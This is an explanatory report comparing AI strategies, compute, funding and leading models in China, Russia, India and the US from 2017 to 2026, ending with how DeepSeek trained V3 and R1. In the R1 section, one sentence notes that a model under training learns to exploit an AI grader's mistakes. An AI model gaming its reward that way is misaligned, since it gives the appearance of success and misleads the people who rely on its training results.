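# The AI programmes of China, Russia and India compared with US efforts, 2017 to 2026

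## What a national AI programme is and what it takes to train a leading model

A national AI programme is a government's effort to develop artificial intelligence in its own country. It usually starts with a published strategy and may go on to include research grants, subsidised computers, stakes in companies and rules on what those companies may sell. China, Russia, India and the United States each have one, but private companies train the leading US models.

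The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, lists 50 notable AI models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea. Russia and India do not appear on the chart, but it covers only selected countries, so their absence does not prove that they produced none. Curators judge which models are notable, based on technical advances, historical importance or citations.

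### The kinds of model

General-purpose AI is meant to handle most mental tasks, from translation to programming, whereas older systems did one job, such as recognising faces. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, uses the term more loosely, for any AI that can do a variety of tasks. It reserves "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses people at all or almost all cognitive tasks. Companies call their goal AGI but define it in different ways, and the usual Chinese term can mean either general-purpose AI or AGI.

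A model of this kind is a very long list of numbers called parameters or weights. Training adjusts them until the model predicts its data well. A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data and then adapted to many uses. A frontier model is at or near the highest capability that any model has reached at the time, so a model that was at the frontier in early 2025 is ordinary by late 2026.

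Some developers keep their models' parameters secret and sell access. Others publish open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. To count as open source, a model must also be released with essentials such as its code, training data and documentation, on terms that let anyone use and change them. For a government with a small budget, this distinction matters less than being able to download the parameters, because it can then adapt a foreign open-weight model without paying for the most expensive stage of training.

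Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design. The developer splits parts of the network into many sub-networks, called "experts", and the model sends each piece of text through only a few. Such a model has a total parameter count and a smaller count of active parameters, which are the ones used on any one piece of text. According to Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, a mixture-of-experts model is cheaper to run than an ordinary "dense" model of the same total size, but more expensive than a dense model with the same number of active parameters, because the idle experts still take up memory.

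Distillation means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". It can be very cheap. Bengio and colleagues cite work in which researchers fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a leading one. The method needs an existing teacher, so it cannot by itself advance the frontier, but it can spread abilities quickly, even from models whose owners keep the parameters secret.

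### Chips, power, data and people

Developers build a leading model in stages. They collect and clean data, then run pre-training, in which the model learns general patterns from a huge body of text. In post-training, they refine the model on chosen examples and reward it for good answers. Pre-training takes the most computing power, or compute. According to Bengio and colleagues, it uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

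The supply chain for those chips depends on a few companies. Nvidia, an American company, designs the chips that provide more than 60% of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford HAI. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, fabricates almost every leading AI chip. Two South Korean firms and one American firm lead in the fast memory that sits beside the chips. No national programme, including the American one, controls the whole supply chain. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held around 71% of global AI compute at the end of 2025.

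Getting enough electricity is a bigger problem than paying for it. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that energy made up only 2–6% of the cost of developing several large models. But the power has to be available in one place. The most demanding training runs on record, such as those for Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, drew more than 100 megawatts, and the largest data centres are now approaching a gigawatt, enough for roughly a million American homes. A site of that size takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). The United States had 5,427 data centres of all kinds in 2025, compared with 449 in China, 251 in Russia and 153 in India. These counts ignore size, and one giant site can have more computing power than hundreds of small ones. The largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has as much computing power as 1.5 million Nvidia H100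 chips.

Leading models train on tens of trillions of tokens, the short pieces of words into which text is split. Most of that text comes from Western sources, and much of it is in English, which gives other countries a practical reason to want their own models. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States and 12% of those about Ethiopia. Developers can also improve models by selecting text carefully and removing duplicates. This helped Olmo 3.1 Think, a model with 32 billion parameters, achieve results comparable on several tests to those of Grok 4, which is nearly 90 times larger.

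In the same 2024 study, research staff, including their shares in the company, accounted for 29–49% of development costs, and chips and other hardware for 47–67%. The United States still has more AI researchers and developers than any other country, but the number moving there has fallen by 89% since 2017, according to Stanford HAI.

### How much compute, and how much money

A short formula links the size of a model to the work of training it:

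C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the number of arithmetic operations, N the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains the six as two operations forward and four backward. On the way forward, each parameter multiplies an incoming number and adds the result to a sum. On the way back, the training program works out how to correct the model, which takes about two operations per parameter to trace the error to earlier layers and two more to compute the parameter's own correction. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a guide for users of the machine-learning library JAX, derives the same rule by adding up the operations layer by layer. It leaves out attention, the step that relates words to each other, which adds little computation when the texts are short.

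Under the rule, training a hypothetical mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters, 20 billion of them active, on 10 trillion tokens would take 6 × (2 × 10^10) × (10^13), or 1.2 × 10^24, operations. Training a dense model with 400 billion parameters on the same data would take twenty times as many.

Estimating a run's cost from its number of operations requires three more numbers: the chip's top speed, the share of that speed the run achieves, and the hourly rent. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use a top speed of about 10^15 operations a second for Nvidia's H800 chip. They assume that pre-training achieves 15–35% of that speed and that renting a chip costs $1.50 to $3 an hour. At 30% of top speed and $2 an hour, the hypothetical run needs about 1.1 million chip-hours, which would take a thousand chips 47 days and cost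 about $2.2 million.

The largest training run Epoch AI has on record, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, some 400 times the invented example. There may be larger runs, since several leading American companies no longer disclose the details. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the compute for one frontier run cost about $500 million and expected the next generation to cost $1 billion to $10 billion.

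Developers pay such sums because additional compute has brought small but regular improvements. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) reports that a model's prediction error is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.057. Ten times the compute lowers the error by about 12%, and a further 12% reduction requires another tenfold increase. This pattern favours developers who can keep multiplying their budgets, although the exact exponent applies to the models of 2020 and a lower prediction error does not always bring a matching gain in useful skills.

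Epoch AI estimates that since 2020 the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year, and the cost of training them 3.5-fold a year. If that trend continues, a sum that pays for one whole leading run today will pay for about one forty-third of a leading run in three years, which is awkward for a finance ministry that fixes its budgets years ahead. For a country content to follow the leaders, matching last year's best model gets cheaper, because better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of two to six each year, according to a 2024 estimate.

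A lab also has to spend more than the price of a single run, because it first runs experiments, generates data and trains models that it never releases. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which about a tenth went into the final runs of released models. For two much smaller Chinese companies, the shares were 22.6% of $141 million at MiniMax and 12.3% of $216 million at Z.ai. At similar ratios, a lab doing the invented $2.2 million run would spend perhaps $10 million to $23 million on research compute, excluding salaries. The widely quoted price of DeepSeek's training run, which startled investors in January 2025, also covered only the final run.

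A company that follows the frontier should, in theory, need fewer experiments, because it can see what worked for others. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea, but Z.ai's does not, and three companies are too few to show whether it is right. The question matters because if most of the cost lies in finding out what works, a state that backs a follower gets far more for its money than one that tries to lead.

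### Five things a state can do

Publishing an AI strategy costs a government little. It doesn't train a model, but it shows ministries, local officials and banks where the leadership wants effort to go. Strategies are now common well beyond the rich countries. Emerging economies accounted for more than half of those newly adopted in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance*.

A national AI programme can fund research institutes and universities, which mostly produce trained people and published ideas. Tsinghua University in Beijing has produced 26 notable models since 2014, as many as Stanford. But in 2025 academia on its own released only one notable model worldwide, while industry released 87. If a programme funds only research, its graduates will probably build the leading models elsewhere.

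Buying or subsidising compute addresses the main cost more directly. The government buys chips, or pays part of the rent, and lets researchers and young companies use them cheaply. *Sovereign AI* (2025) describes the IndiaAI Mission as working partly in this way, pairing state-backed computing with privately built tools. How the government shares out the chips matters as much as how many it buys. Ten thousand chips wired together can train one large model, but if they are divided among a hundred users, they will support only small projects.

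A state can also invest in firms, directly or through a state-linked investor (a government fund or state-controlled company). Saudi Arabia has gone further and launched its own AI company, HUMAIN. State investment can keep a lab going through years without profit, but it also leaves officials to choose which firms to back in a field where the leaders change quickly.

Finally, a government acts as customer or regulator. It buys AI systems, which gives developers revenue and difficult practical problems to solve. It also decides what data developers may use, which models they may release and who may buy advanced chips. One country's export controls on chips can raise the cost of another country's programme, regardless of that programme's budget.

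Many governments say they want a sovereign model, meaning one they consider to be under national control, but they define control differently. *Sovereign AI* divides the subject into data, compute, models and norms, while Stanford HAI lists infrastructure, data, models, applications and talent. A country can be strong in one of these areas and depend on other countries for the rest. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) reports that India has models in its national languages but still depends on foreign capital and chips. According to the same paper, very few countries can bring together enough computing power, data, skilled people and money to build models that compete at the frontier.

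### State, private and in between

Calling a lab "state" or "private" describes its ownership, but does not necessarily tell us who pays for its compute or who chooses its goals. Sber, Russia's largest bank and a developer of its own AI models, is under state control. The government bought half of its shares plus one from the central bank in 2020 (The Moscow Times, 2020), and other investors own the rest. A lab inside such a bank has the state as its main owner but must also satisfy paying customers. Elsewhere, a lab with no state shareholder may train on subsidised chips or earn much of its revenue from ministries.

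These are the main public bodies and companies in the four countries.

| Country | Public bodies and programmes | Companies and labs |
|---|---|---|
| United States | White House; Commerce Department; Defense Department | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI); Nvidia for chips |
| China | State Council; industry and science ministries; state investment funds | DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax, ByteDance; Huawei for chips |
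| India | IndiaAI Mission; Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology; the translation platform Bhashini | Sarvam AI, Reliance, Tata |
| Russia | Presidential administration; economic and digital development ministries | Sber (state-controlled bank), Yandex (search company) |

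## 2017 to 2024: the first national strategies and the private labs that overtook them

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017. NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, published a discussion paper titled *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* in June 2018. President Vladimir Putin signed Russia's strategy in October 2019. Most AI systems in those years did only one job each, and officials planned for systems of that kind. All three strategies predate GPT-3, the language model that showed how much could be gained by making such models larger. The American company OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020 and released ChatGPT in November 2022.

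### Goals with dates and goals without

The State Council set China's goals in three steps, according to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), an English version by a group of China specialists.

| By | Technical goal | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep pace with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory; some technologies lead the world | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
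| 2030 | Lead the world in theory, technology and applications; become its main centre of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

A trillion yuan was worth about $150 billion at the time. The targets for the core industry required growth of just over 20% a year, which is fast but not extraordinary for a young industry. The State Council did not define which businesses belonged to the core.

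China's 2017 New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan claimed a world lead in speech and image recognition, but acknowledged that the country lacked major original results, lagged in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and had far too few top researchers. The plan gave no ministry the task of training a leading model. Companies were to choose the technical routes and lead in setting product standards, while government handled planning, policy support, safety and regulation.

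Triolo and Goodrich (2018) point out in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* that Chinese technology giants had put a great deal of time and money into AI well before the government set any targets. The industry ministry added a three-year action plan for 2018–2020, available in English as DigiChina's *Translation* (2017).

India's paper has no timetable comparable to China's. NITI Aayog chose five sectors (healthcare, agriculture, education, cities and transport) in which it thought private investment alone would not produce what society needed. McKinsey, for example, had placed agriculture in the bottom third of 19 sectors for the value AI might add, so companies had little reason to invest in it, even though the Indian economy depends on it.

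The think tank NITI Aayog wanted India to use its "late-movers' advantage" in technology. Because the country was some distance from producing pioneering AI, it should adapt foreign technology to Indian needs while building up its own research. Solutions that worked in India could then go to other developing countries, making India what NITI Aayog called a "garage" for 40% of the world. Its proposals included two tiers of research centres, a shared computing platform called AIRAWAT, a marketplace for data and models, and an international laboratory modelled on CERN, the particle-physics centre near Geneva. Abraham, Hickok and colleagues (2018), in *NITI Aayog Discussion Paper*, welcomed the think tank's paper as a step towards a comprehensive document. That is a fair description, since the paper was meant to start a discussion and the government had not yet committed itself to anything in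 it.

Putin's decree sets a few very ambitious goals and many vague ones. The English text is *Decree of the President of the Russian Federation* (2019), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). By 2024 Russia was to have developed microprocessors as fast and energy-efficient as any in the world, built high-performance data centres, and created open-source AI libraries that programmers worldwide would use. By 2030 Russian AI processors were to be selling widely at home and abroad, and the shortage of AI specialists was to have ended. The decree also called for a "significant increase" in research papers, citations and trained people by 2024, but gave no figures.

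CSET (2019) criticised these measures as vague and noted that the decree put a government commission in charge without making clear who led it or to whom it reported. The first criticism is slightly unfair, since the decree required the government to write an action plan with target values for 2024 and 2030. But no one could have judged in 2024, from the strategy alone, whether most of it had succeeded.

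### Three strategies without a budget

None of these documents has a total sum in it, for different reasons.

China's State Council wanted public money to guide private money. Ministries were to draw on existing funds for basic research, shared technologies and demonstration projects, while tax breaks, venture capital and partnerships with companies were to supply much of the rest. The plan also provided for one new national research project on AI, alongside related work under existing programmes for chips, supercomputers and brain science. Many provinces and cities added their own subsidies, so even a published central budget would not have shown how much the Chinese state spent in total.

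Putin ordered his government to set aside money for AI in every draft federal budget from 2020 to 2030. The strategy lists the other funding sources as state corporations, companies with a state shareholding, development institutions and private investors, but it commits none of them to an amount. A collection of Russian policy documents that CSET translated includes a think tank's rather pessimistic assessment of Russian AI, which recommends vastly increased funding.

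NITI Aayog deliberately left out costs because it wanted wider consultation before settling details, which was reasonable for a discussion paper. But it meant that India had no programme to fund the paper's ideas when the period of large language models began.

### What the strategies contained on general-purpose AI

Matthew Johnson, a researcher at the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, argues in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025) that China has pursued artificial general intelligence (AGI) since 2017. He bases this partly on a phrase in the 2017 plan that he translates as "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory". He also writes that Chinese policy in 2017 and 2018 did not yet use the term for AGI.

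The Chinese original, the State Council's *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017), does contain the term once, in a box of research topics. The translators at DigiChina rendered it as "common AI data models", so anyone who read only the English would have missed it. Their reading is defensible, because the Chinese words can mean either mathematical models of general AI or general mathematical models for AI. Other passages support Johnson more strongly. In them, the State Council asks for AI that generalises well and for systems combining people and machines whose learning and thinking approach or exceed the human level. Still, these are a few lines in a very long list that also covers quantum computing, drones and smart courts. They show that the drafters knew of the idea, but not that there was a national drive to build it.

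The list also includes software that would understand and generate text in many styles and languages and on many subjects. That is close to a description of ChatGPT, which was released five years later. The software is the last of eight "key general technologies", after virtual reality and chips, and nothing suggests that officials expected it to do much of the work they had assigned to the other seven.

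Russia was the most explicit of the three about pursuing artificial general intelligence. The decree makes this the goal of basic research and defines it as AI that can, like a person, solve various problems, think, interact and adapt to changing conditions. The suggested approaches included simulating the collective decisions of a bee swarm or an anthill, and methods that could learn from a negligible amount of data. Within months, OpenAI researchers published the scaling laws described earlier, and the field's leaders took the opposite approach, training ever larger models on ever more text.

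In 2018, NITI Aayog explained the difference between narrow and general AI, reported that most experts thought general AI was a long way off, and planned for the narrow kind. That was sensible given what anyone knew at the time, but it left India without a plan for the technology that arrived in 2022.

### Beijing's institutes and Wu Dao 2.0

In October 2018 Xi Jinping held a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, and urged scientists to pursue research in unexplored areas. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a non-profit laboratory whose founding members included technology companies, universities and research institutes, opened the following month.

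BAAI began work on its large model, Wu Dao, in October 2020, five months after OpenAI announced GPT-3. By March 2021, Wu Dao was a family of four models. *Large Language Models for Chinese*, a news item, describes the academy as funded by the Chinese government and credits the models to more than 100 scientists at universities and technology companies. One model handled language, another wrote captions for pictures, and another worked on proteins. The largest could write poems and answer questions, and had 11.3 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. The researchers hoped that Wu Dao would help people deal with Beijing's bureaucracy, including the motor vehicle office.

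Wu Dao 2.0 followed at the end of May 2021 with 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3 and more than any other known model. BAAI trained it on 4.9 terabytes of text and images, including 1.2 terabytes each of Chinese and English text. In demonstrations it wrote essays and traditional couplets, described pictures, generated nearly photorealistic images from descriptions, produced dialogue for a virtual celebrity and predicted the shapes of proteins.

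Wu Dao 2.0's 1.75 trillion parameters impressed the press more than they should have. It was a mixture-of-experts model and GPT-3 a dense one, so we can infer little from the total about how much computing went into Wu Dao 2.0 or how good it was. In June 2021 outsiders still knew little about how BAAI had trained the model, what was in its data or what practical use it might have. Demonstrations of this kind show that a model can do something at least once, but not how often it fails.

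Wu Dao 2.0 and the other model results from these years are now only historical measures of ability. Turing Post's *Which Chinese LLM Is Best in 2026?* lists Moonshot's Kimi K3 with 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active. It also recommends DeepSeek V4-Flash for reasoning, programming and work as an agent. That model has only about 200 billion parameters in total, roughly a ninth as many as Wu Dao 2.0, with 13 billion active.

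A sister institute with a similar name, the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), took a different approach. Song-Chun Zhu, a computer vision expert who had returned from the University of California, Los Angeles, founded it in 2020. According to Johnson, the city government, the science ministry and the education ministry backed it, with Peking and Tsinghua universities as partners. Two years before ChatGPT, this public body's task was already basic research on "general intelligent agents" with the core mental abilities of a human.

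Neither institute went on to make China's leading models, but the state's early spending was still useful because it gave researchers practice on a large project, and some of them took that experience into companies. Tang Jie, the Tsinghua professor who led the Wu Dao project, had already helped to found Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai. Yang Zhilin, who worked on Wu Dao, went on to found Moonshot in 2023.

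The boundary between state and private AI work in China was blurred from the beginning. Ding and Xiao (2023), in *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape*, examined 26 large models developed in the country. Government, companies and universities often worked together on such projects, and Ding and Xiao describe this collaboration as an important support for the work.

### ChatGPT and the rush in China

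OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free website on November 30, 2022. It ran on a language model from the GPT-3.5 series, which the company had trained further on human ratings of its answers so that it would follow ordinary requests. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023. That month, Microsoft announced a new investment in OpenAI, reportedly of $10 billion.

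Much of the technology behind ChatGPT was already in the scientific literature, but now anyone could try it, and one model could draft a letter, translate it, explain a tax rule and correct a computer program. The national strategies had divided AI by technique or by sector, with one programme for translation and another for education or medicine. It now looked more promising to build a single very good model and adapt it. This favoured whoever could pay for such a model, and OpenAI had shown that private investors would fund one.

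China's large companies responded to ChatGPT within months. Baidu, which runs the country's best-known search engine, opened its chatbot Ernie Bot for testing on March 16, 2023. The security company 360 demonstrated its own chatbot on March 29, and Alibaba invited testers on April 7, according to DataFunTalk's *Overview of Chinese Companies' ChatGPT-like Products and Large Language Model Initiatives*.

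The public had to wait longer, because the Chinese government required approval before release. The first eight approved models, led by Ernie Bot, reached the public only in August. In *Large language model development in China thrives, but geopolitics may spell trouble*, the Berlin think tank MERICS blames the late start on these heavy requirements. The requirements explain the five months between Baidu's test and its launch, but not the fifteen weeks between ChatGPT's appearance and that test, when no large Chinese company had a comparable chatbot open even to testers.

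Once approvals began, the list quickly grew to 117 models. KrASIA's *China's Surge in AI Sees Large Language Models Take Center Stage* divides the developers into big internet platforms, companies that had specialised in computer vision, and start-ups inspired by ChatGPT. Kai-Fu Lee, a former Microsoft executive, founded 01.AI in March 2023. Wang Xiaochuan, who had run the search engine Sogou, started Baichuan in April with $50 million. By October it had raised another $300 million from investors including Alibaba and the games and messaging company Tencent. While developing its own Qwen models, Alibaba also put billions of dollars into at least five of the leading start-ups, according to MERICS. Triolo and Schaefer (2024) observed in *China's Generative AI Ecosystem in 2024* that by June 2024 only the United States had more developers of language models than China.

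Public bodies, mostly local ones, joined in. In May 2023 the city of Beijing issued measures to pool computing power from several cloud providers, create open training data, pay for research on large models and explore "new paths" to general-purpose AI, including robots and designs inspired by the brain. Johnson calls this the first systematic local policy to treat AGI as achievable. In December Inner Mongolia held a contest in general-purpose AI that drew more than 120 companies. Days later a similar contest in Anhui province drew over 300 teams, and some winners could get subsidies worth millions of dollars if they set up there.

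A prize for moving to Anhui is probably a good way to attract businesses, but it does not pay for a frontier training run. The larger traceable sums in 2023 came from companies and their investors. The United States restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later.

### Russia and India answer

Russia's two best-known AI developers also introduced generative AI products within half a year. Sber, the state-controlled bank, opened its chatbot GigaChat to invited testers in April 2023. Yandex added the first version of YandexGPT to its voice assistant, Alice, in May.

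In June 2022, before ChatGPT existed, Yandex had already released YaLM 100B, an open-weight model with 100 billion parameters. The company trained it for 65 days on 800 of Nvidia's A100 chips, or about 1.25 million chip-hours. This was a serious effort for its time, and it relied on American hardware. The first Russian chatbots came from a bank and a search company with customers to serve, and the national strategy's interest in bee swarms played no visible part in them.

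The argument in India began at an event in Delhi in June 2023. Rajan Anandan, a venture capitalist who had once run Google in India, asked Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, how a small Indian team with $10 million might build a foundation model. Altman replied that it was "totally hopeless to compete with us on training foundation models", that it was their job to try anyway, and that he believed both things.

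The first half of the answer was quoted much more widely than the second. C. P. Gurnani, then head of the Indian IT company Tech Mahindra, wrote that he accepted the challenge. Anandan replied that no one should underestimate Indian entrepreneurs and that they intended to try. Altman then complained that his words had been taken out of context, because the question had been about competing with $10 million. He thought a better question was what a start-up could do that nobody had done before.

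He was right on the narrow point that $10 million could not pay for a rival to GPT-4, which he had said two months earlier cost more than $100 million to train. At the ratios given earlier for OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, $10 million would leave $1 million to $2.3 million for the final training run, even if none of it went on salaries. That could pay for a useful small model.

The remark applied less well to India as a whole, because large Indian companies could have raised far more than $10 million. But for a government following NITI Aayog's late-mover approach, adapting someone else's model might make more sense than building one.

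The Indian developers who took up the challenge mostly aimed at that kind of work. Tech Mahindra set out to build a model for Hindi and its dialects. The start-up Sarvam AI raised $41 million in December 2023, partly from Peak XV, the investment firm where Anandan works. Its early Hindi model, OpenHathi, was adapted from Meta's open-weight Llama 2. Altman's challenge had been to train a foundation model from scratch, and by the end of 2024 no Indian developer had produced one near the frontier.

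### The strategies against their own targets

China did best on the goals for which it had set figures. In July 2023 the industry ministry put the core AI industry at 500 billion yuan, above the 400 billion planned for 2025. Nobody had fixed what counted as core, however, so the ministry could choose what to include when it measured its own progress. Hitting the target also does not prove that the plan caused the growth, because the big companies were already investing before July 2017. The plan may have helped by making local officials and banks more confident that AI was safe to support, but that effect is hard to separate from the general boom.

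The technical goal for 2020, to keep pace with the most advanced countries, is easier to judge for language models, and there China missed it. BAAI started Wu Dao only after GPT-3 was out, and Baidu opened its chatbot to testers more than three months after ChatGPT's release. These delays were short by the standards of industrial policy, though, and the lists of approved models show how many Chinese developers could soon produce similar models. China reached another goal early, since the State Council had wanted initial AI regulations and a safety assessment system by 2025, and the approval process was working in 2023.

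Russia missed its hardest target, as no Russian processor of 2024 matched the leading foreign ones. TSMC had made the country's best-known designs, Elbrus and Baikal, at its factories in Taiwan, but stopped after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. When Putin revised the strategy in February 2024, the new text referred to "unilateral restrictive measures introduced by unfriendly countries", according to TASS, the state news agency. It also added a definition of large generative models, according to DataGuidance's *Russia*.

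The other Russian goals for 2024 fared better, partly because they were loosely worded. Sber and Yandex built powerful supercomputers with Nvidia chips. CatBoost, an AI library written by Russian programmers, is used around the world, but Yandex released it in 2017, two years before the decree.

India's strategy paper set no dated targets, so it has to be judged by what happened to its proposals. The shared computing platform took about five years. A government research centre in Pune built AIRAWAT, which ranked 75th among the world's supercomputers in May 2023. It was a respectable research facility, but small compared with the clusters on which American companies were training their models. The international laboratory modelled on CERN was never built. India got a funded national programme in March 2024, when the cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, almost six years after the strategy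 paper and sixteen months after the release of ChatGPT.

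## DeepSeek in January 2025: a privately funded lab reaches the leading group

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, China, released the language model V3 in December 2024 and the reasoning model R1 on January 20, 2025. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of working before it answers. R1, which anyone could download, roughly matched OpenAI's o1, the best-known reasoning model, in mathematics and programming. Within a week, DeepSeek's chatbot was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, and Nvidia's share price had fallen by about 17%.

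### A hedge fund's laboratory

Liang Wenfeng studied AI at Zhejiang University and co-founded High-Flyer, a hedge fund that uses AI to trade, in the mid-2010s. By 2021 the fund managed over 100 billion yuan (about $15 billion). In *The Madness of High-Flyer*, Yu Lili (于丽丽, 2023) describes how the fund bought more computing power than trading required. It spent about 200 million yuan on a machine with 1,100 chips, then 1 billion yuan on another with about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips. In 2023 no more than five companies in China had that many.

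High-Flyer announced in April 2023 that it would work on AGI, and set up DeepSeek a month later. Fortune (2025) links the move to regulatory pressure on Chinese funds like it and to the country's growing interest in AI. That may explain the timing, but High-Flyer had started building its big cluster in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Liang attributed the move to curiosity. He told Yu that venture capitalists wanted products and a way to cash out quickly, which did not suit a lab that put research first.

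DeepSeek used High-Flyer's money, computers and, at first, some of its staff. In March 2025 Liang owned 84% of the company and people connected with the fund owned the rest, according to Dataconomy's *Why DeepSeek CEO is turning down millions in funding* (2025). Tencent and Alibaba were among those that tried to invest, according to GZERO Media's *DeepSeek says no to outside investment for now*. DeepSeek took no outside money until 2026.

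The state did not fund the lab, but it helped indirectly by paying for much of the researchers' training, since China's leading universities are public. In a July 2024 interview, which appears in English in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, Liang described his researchers as mostly new graduates and doctoral students from top universities. Nobody on the team behind V2, the company's previous large model, had come back from abroad.

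### How V3 saved computing power

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a design with 61 layers. Each layer after the first three contains 257 small expert networks, one of which processes every token. The layer also scores the other 256 for each token, sends the token to the eight with the highest scores, and adds up their results, weighted by score.

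Models of this kind tend to send most tokens to a few experts, so the rest learn little and their chips sit idle. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert a small positive or negative adjustment that affects only which experts are chosen. After every training step, the program lowers the adjustment for overused experts and raises it for underused ones. In a trial on a model with 229 billion parameters, this raised the score on a school mathematics test from 70.7% to 74.5%, although the score on a broad knowledge test fell by about a point.

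V3 also saves memory. A model stores lists of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token so that it doesn't have to recompute them each time it produces a new one. In a long conversation, these lists fill the chip's memory. V3 instead stores one short compressed list per token in each layer and computes the keys and values from it. This list has 576 numbers, whereas ordinary attention with V3's dimensions would store 32,768 for each token in each layer (128 attention heads, with 128 numbers each for the key and the value).

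This mostly makes a model cheaper to run. DeepSeek had already used the method in V2, which it offered in May 2024 at 1 yuan per million tokens, about a seventieth of the price of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent then cut their own prices.

DeepSeek sped up V3's training by using less precise numbers. Developers commonly use 16 bits for each number, but V3's training did most of its multiplications with 8, which in theory doubles the speed. An 8-bit number can take so few values that one very large entry in a table forces crude rounding of all the others. DeepSeek therefore scaled the numbers in small groups, such as 128 at a time, so that an extreme value affected the rounding only within its own group. It also added up partial results at higher precision and kept 16 or 32 bits for sensitive parts such as attention. In trials on two smaller models, the prediction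 error stayed within 0.25% of that in a 16-bit run.

The chips also had to exchange a lot of data, because a token's experts may sit on different machines. They would have spent about as long communicating as calculating, so DeepSeek limited each token to experts on four machines and wrote software that let the chips calculate on one batch while exchanging data for another.

### Training on answers that a program can check

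R1 began with an experiment called R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company took V3 after pre-training and trained it by trial and error on problems with known answers, without showing it any examples of good reasoning.

For each problem the model wrote 16 solutions. A program compared the final answer with the correct one or, for programming tasks, ran the code against a set of tests. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one 0, with a separate reward for laying out the solution in the required format. The program then worked out how each solution compared with the rest of its group:

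A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Here r is the reward for one solution, and A measures how strongly training should encourage or discourage solutions like it. Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers are right, and ignore the format reward. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so A is +1.73 for each right answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. The program adjusts the parameters to make the right solutions more likely, but limits how much any single step can change the model. If all 16 answers are right, or all wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem, so training needs problems that the model solves only some of the time.

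An older method, PPO, trains a second model of about the same size to estimate how well each solution will turn out. DeepSeek used the group average instead, which saved computation. It also did not use an AI model to grade the reasoning tasks, because a model under training learns to exploit the grader's mistakes. This restricts the method to tasks with checkable answers. DeepSeek left out even mathematical proofs, which it could not reliably check.

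R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. When the researchers took the most common answer from several attempts, the score reached 86.7%. Its solutions became much longer, and late in training the word "wait" began to appear often as the model went back over its steps. Part of the gain came suddenly after step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of a solution.

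The model's ability to reason came partly from V3's pre-training data, which contained a great deal of mathematics and code. The researchers acknowledge that some of the web pages in that data included many answers written by OpenAI's models, but deny adding such text on purpose. If it helped, DeepSeek benefited from OpenAI's spending for free, but nobody outside the company can tell how much.

R1-Zero's solutions were awkward to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese partway through. To make R1, DeepSeek first trained V3 on a few thousand clearly written examples and repeated the trial-and-error stage. It then trained V3 again on about 800,000 examples, three-quarters of them reasoning problems, and finished with another round of trial and error that also rewarded helpfulness and safety.

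| Test | V3 | R1 | OpenAI o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics (% correct) | 39.2 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| Codeforces, competitive programming (rating) | 1,134 | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software (% solved) | 42.0 | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science (% correct) | 59.1 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| SimpleQA, short factual questions (% correct) | 24.9 | 30.1 | 47.0 |

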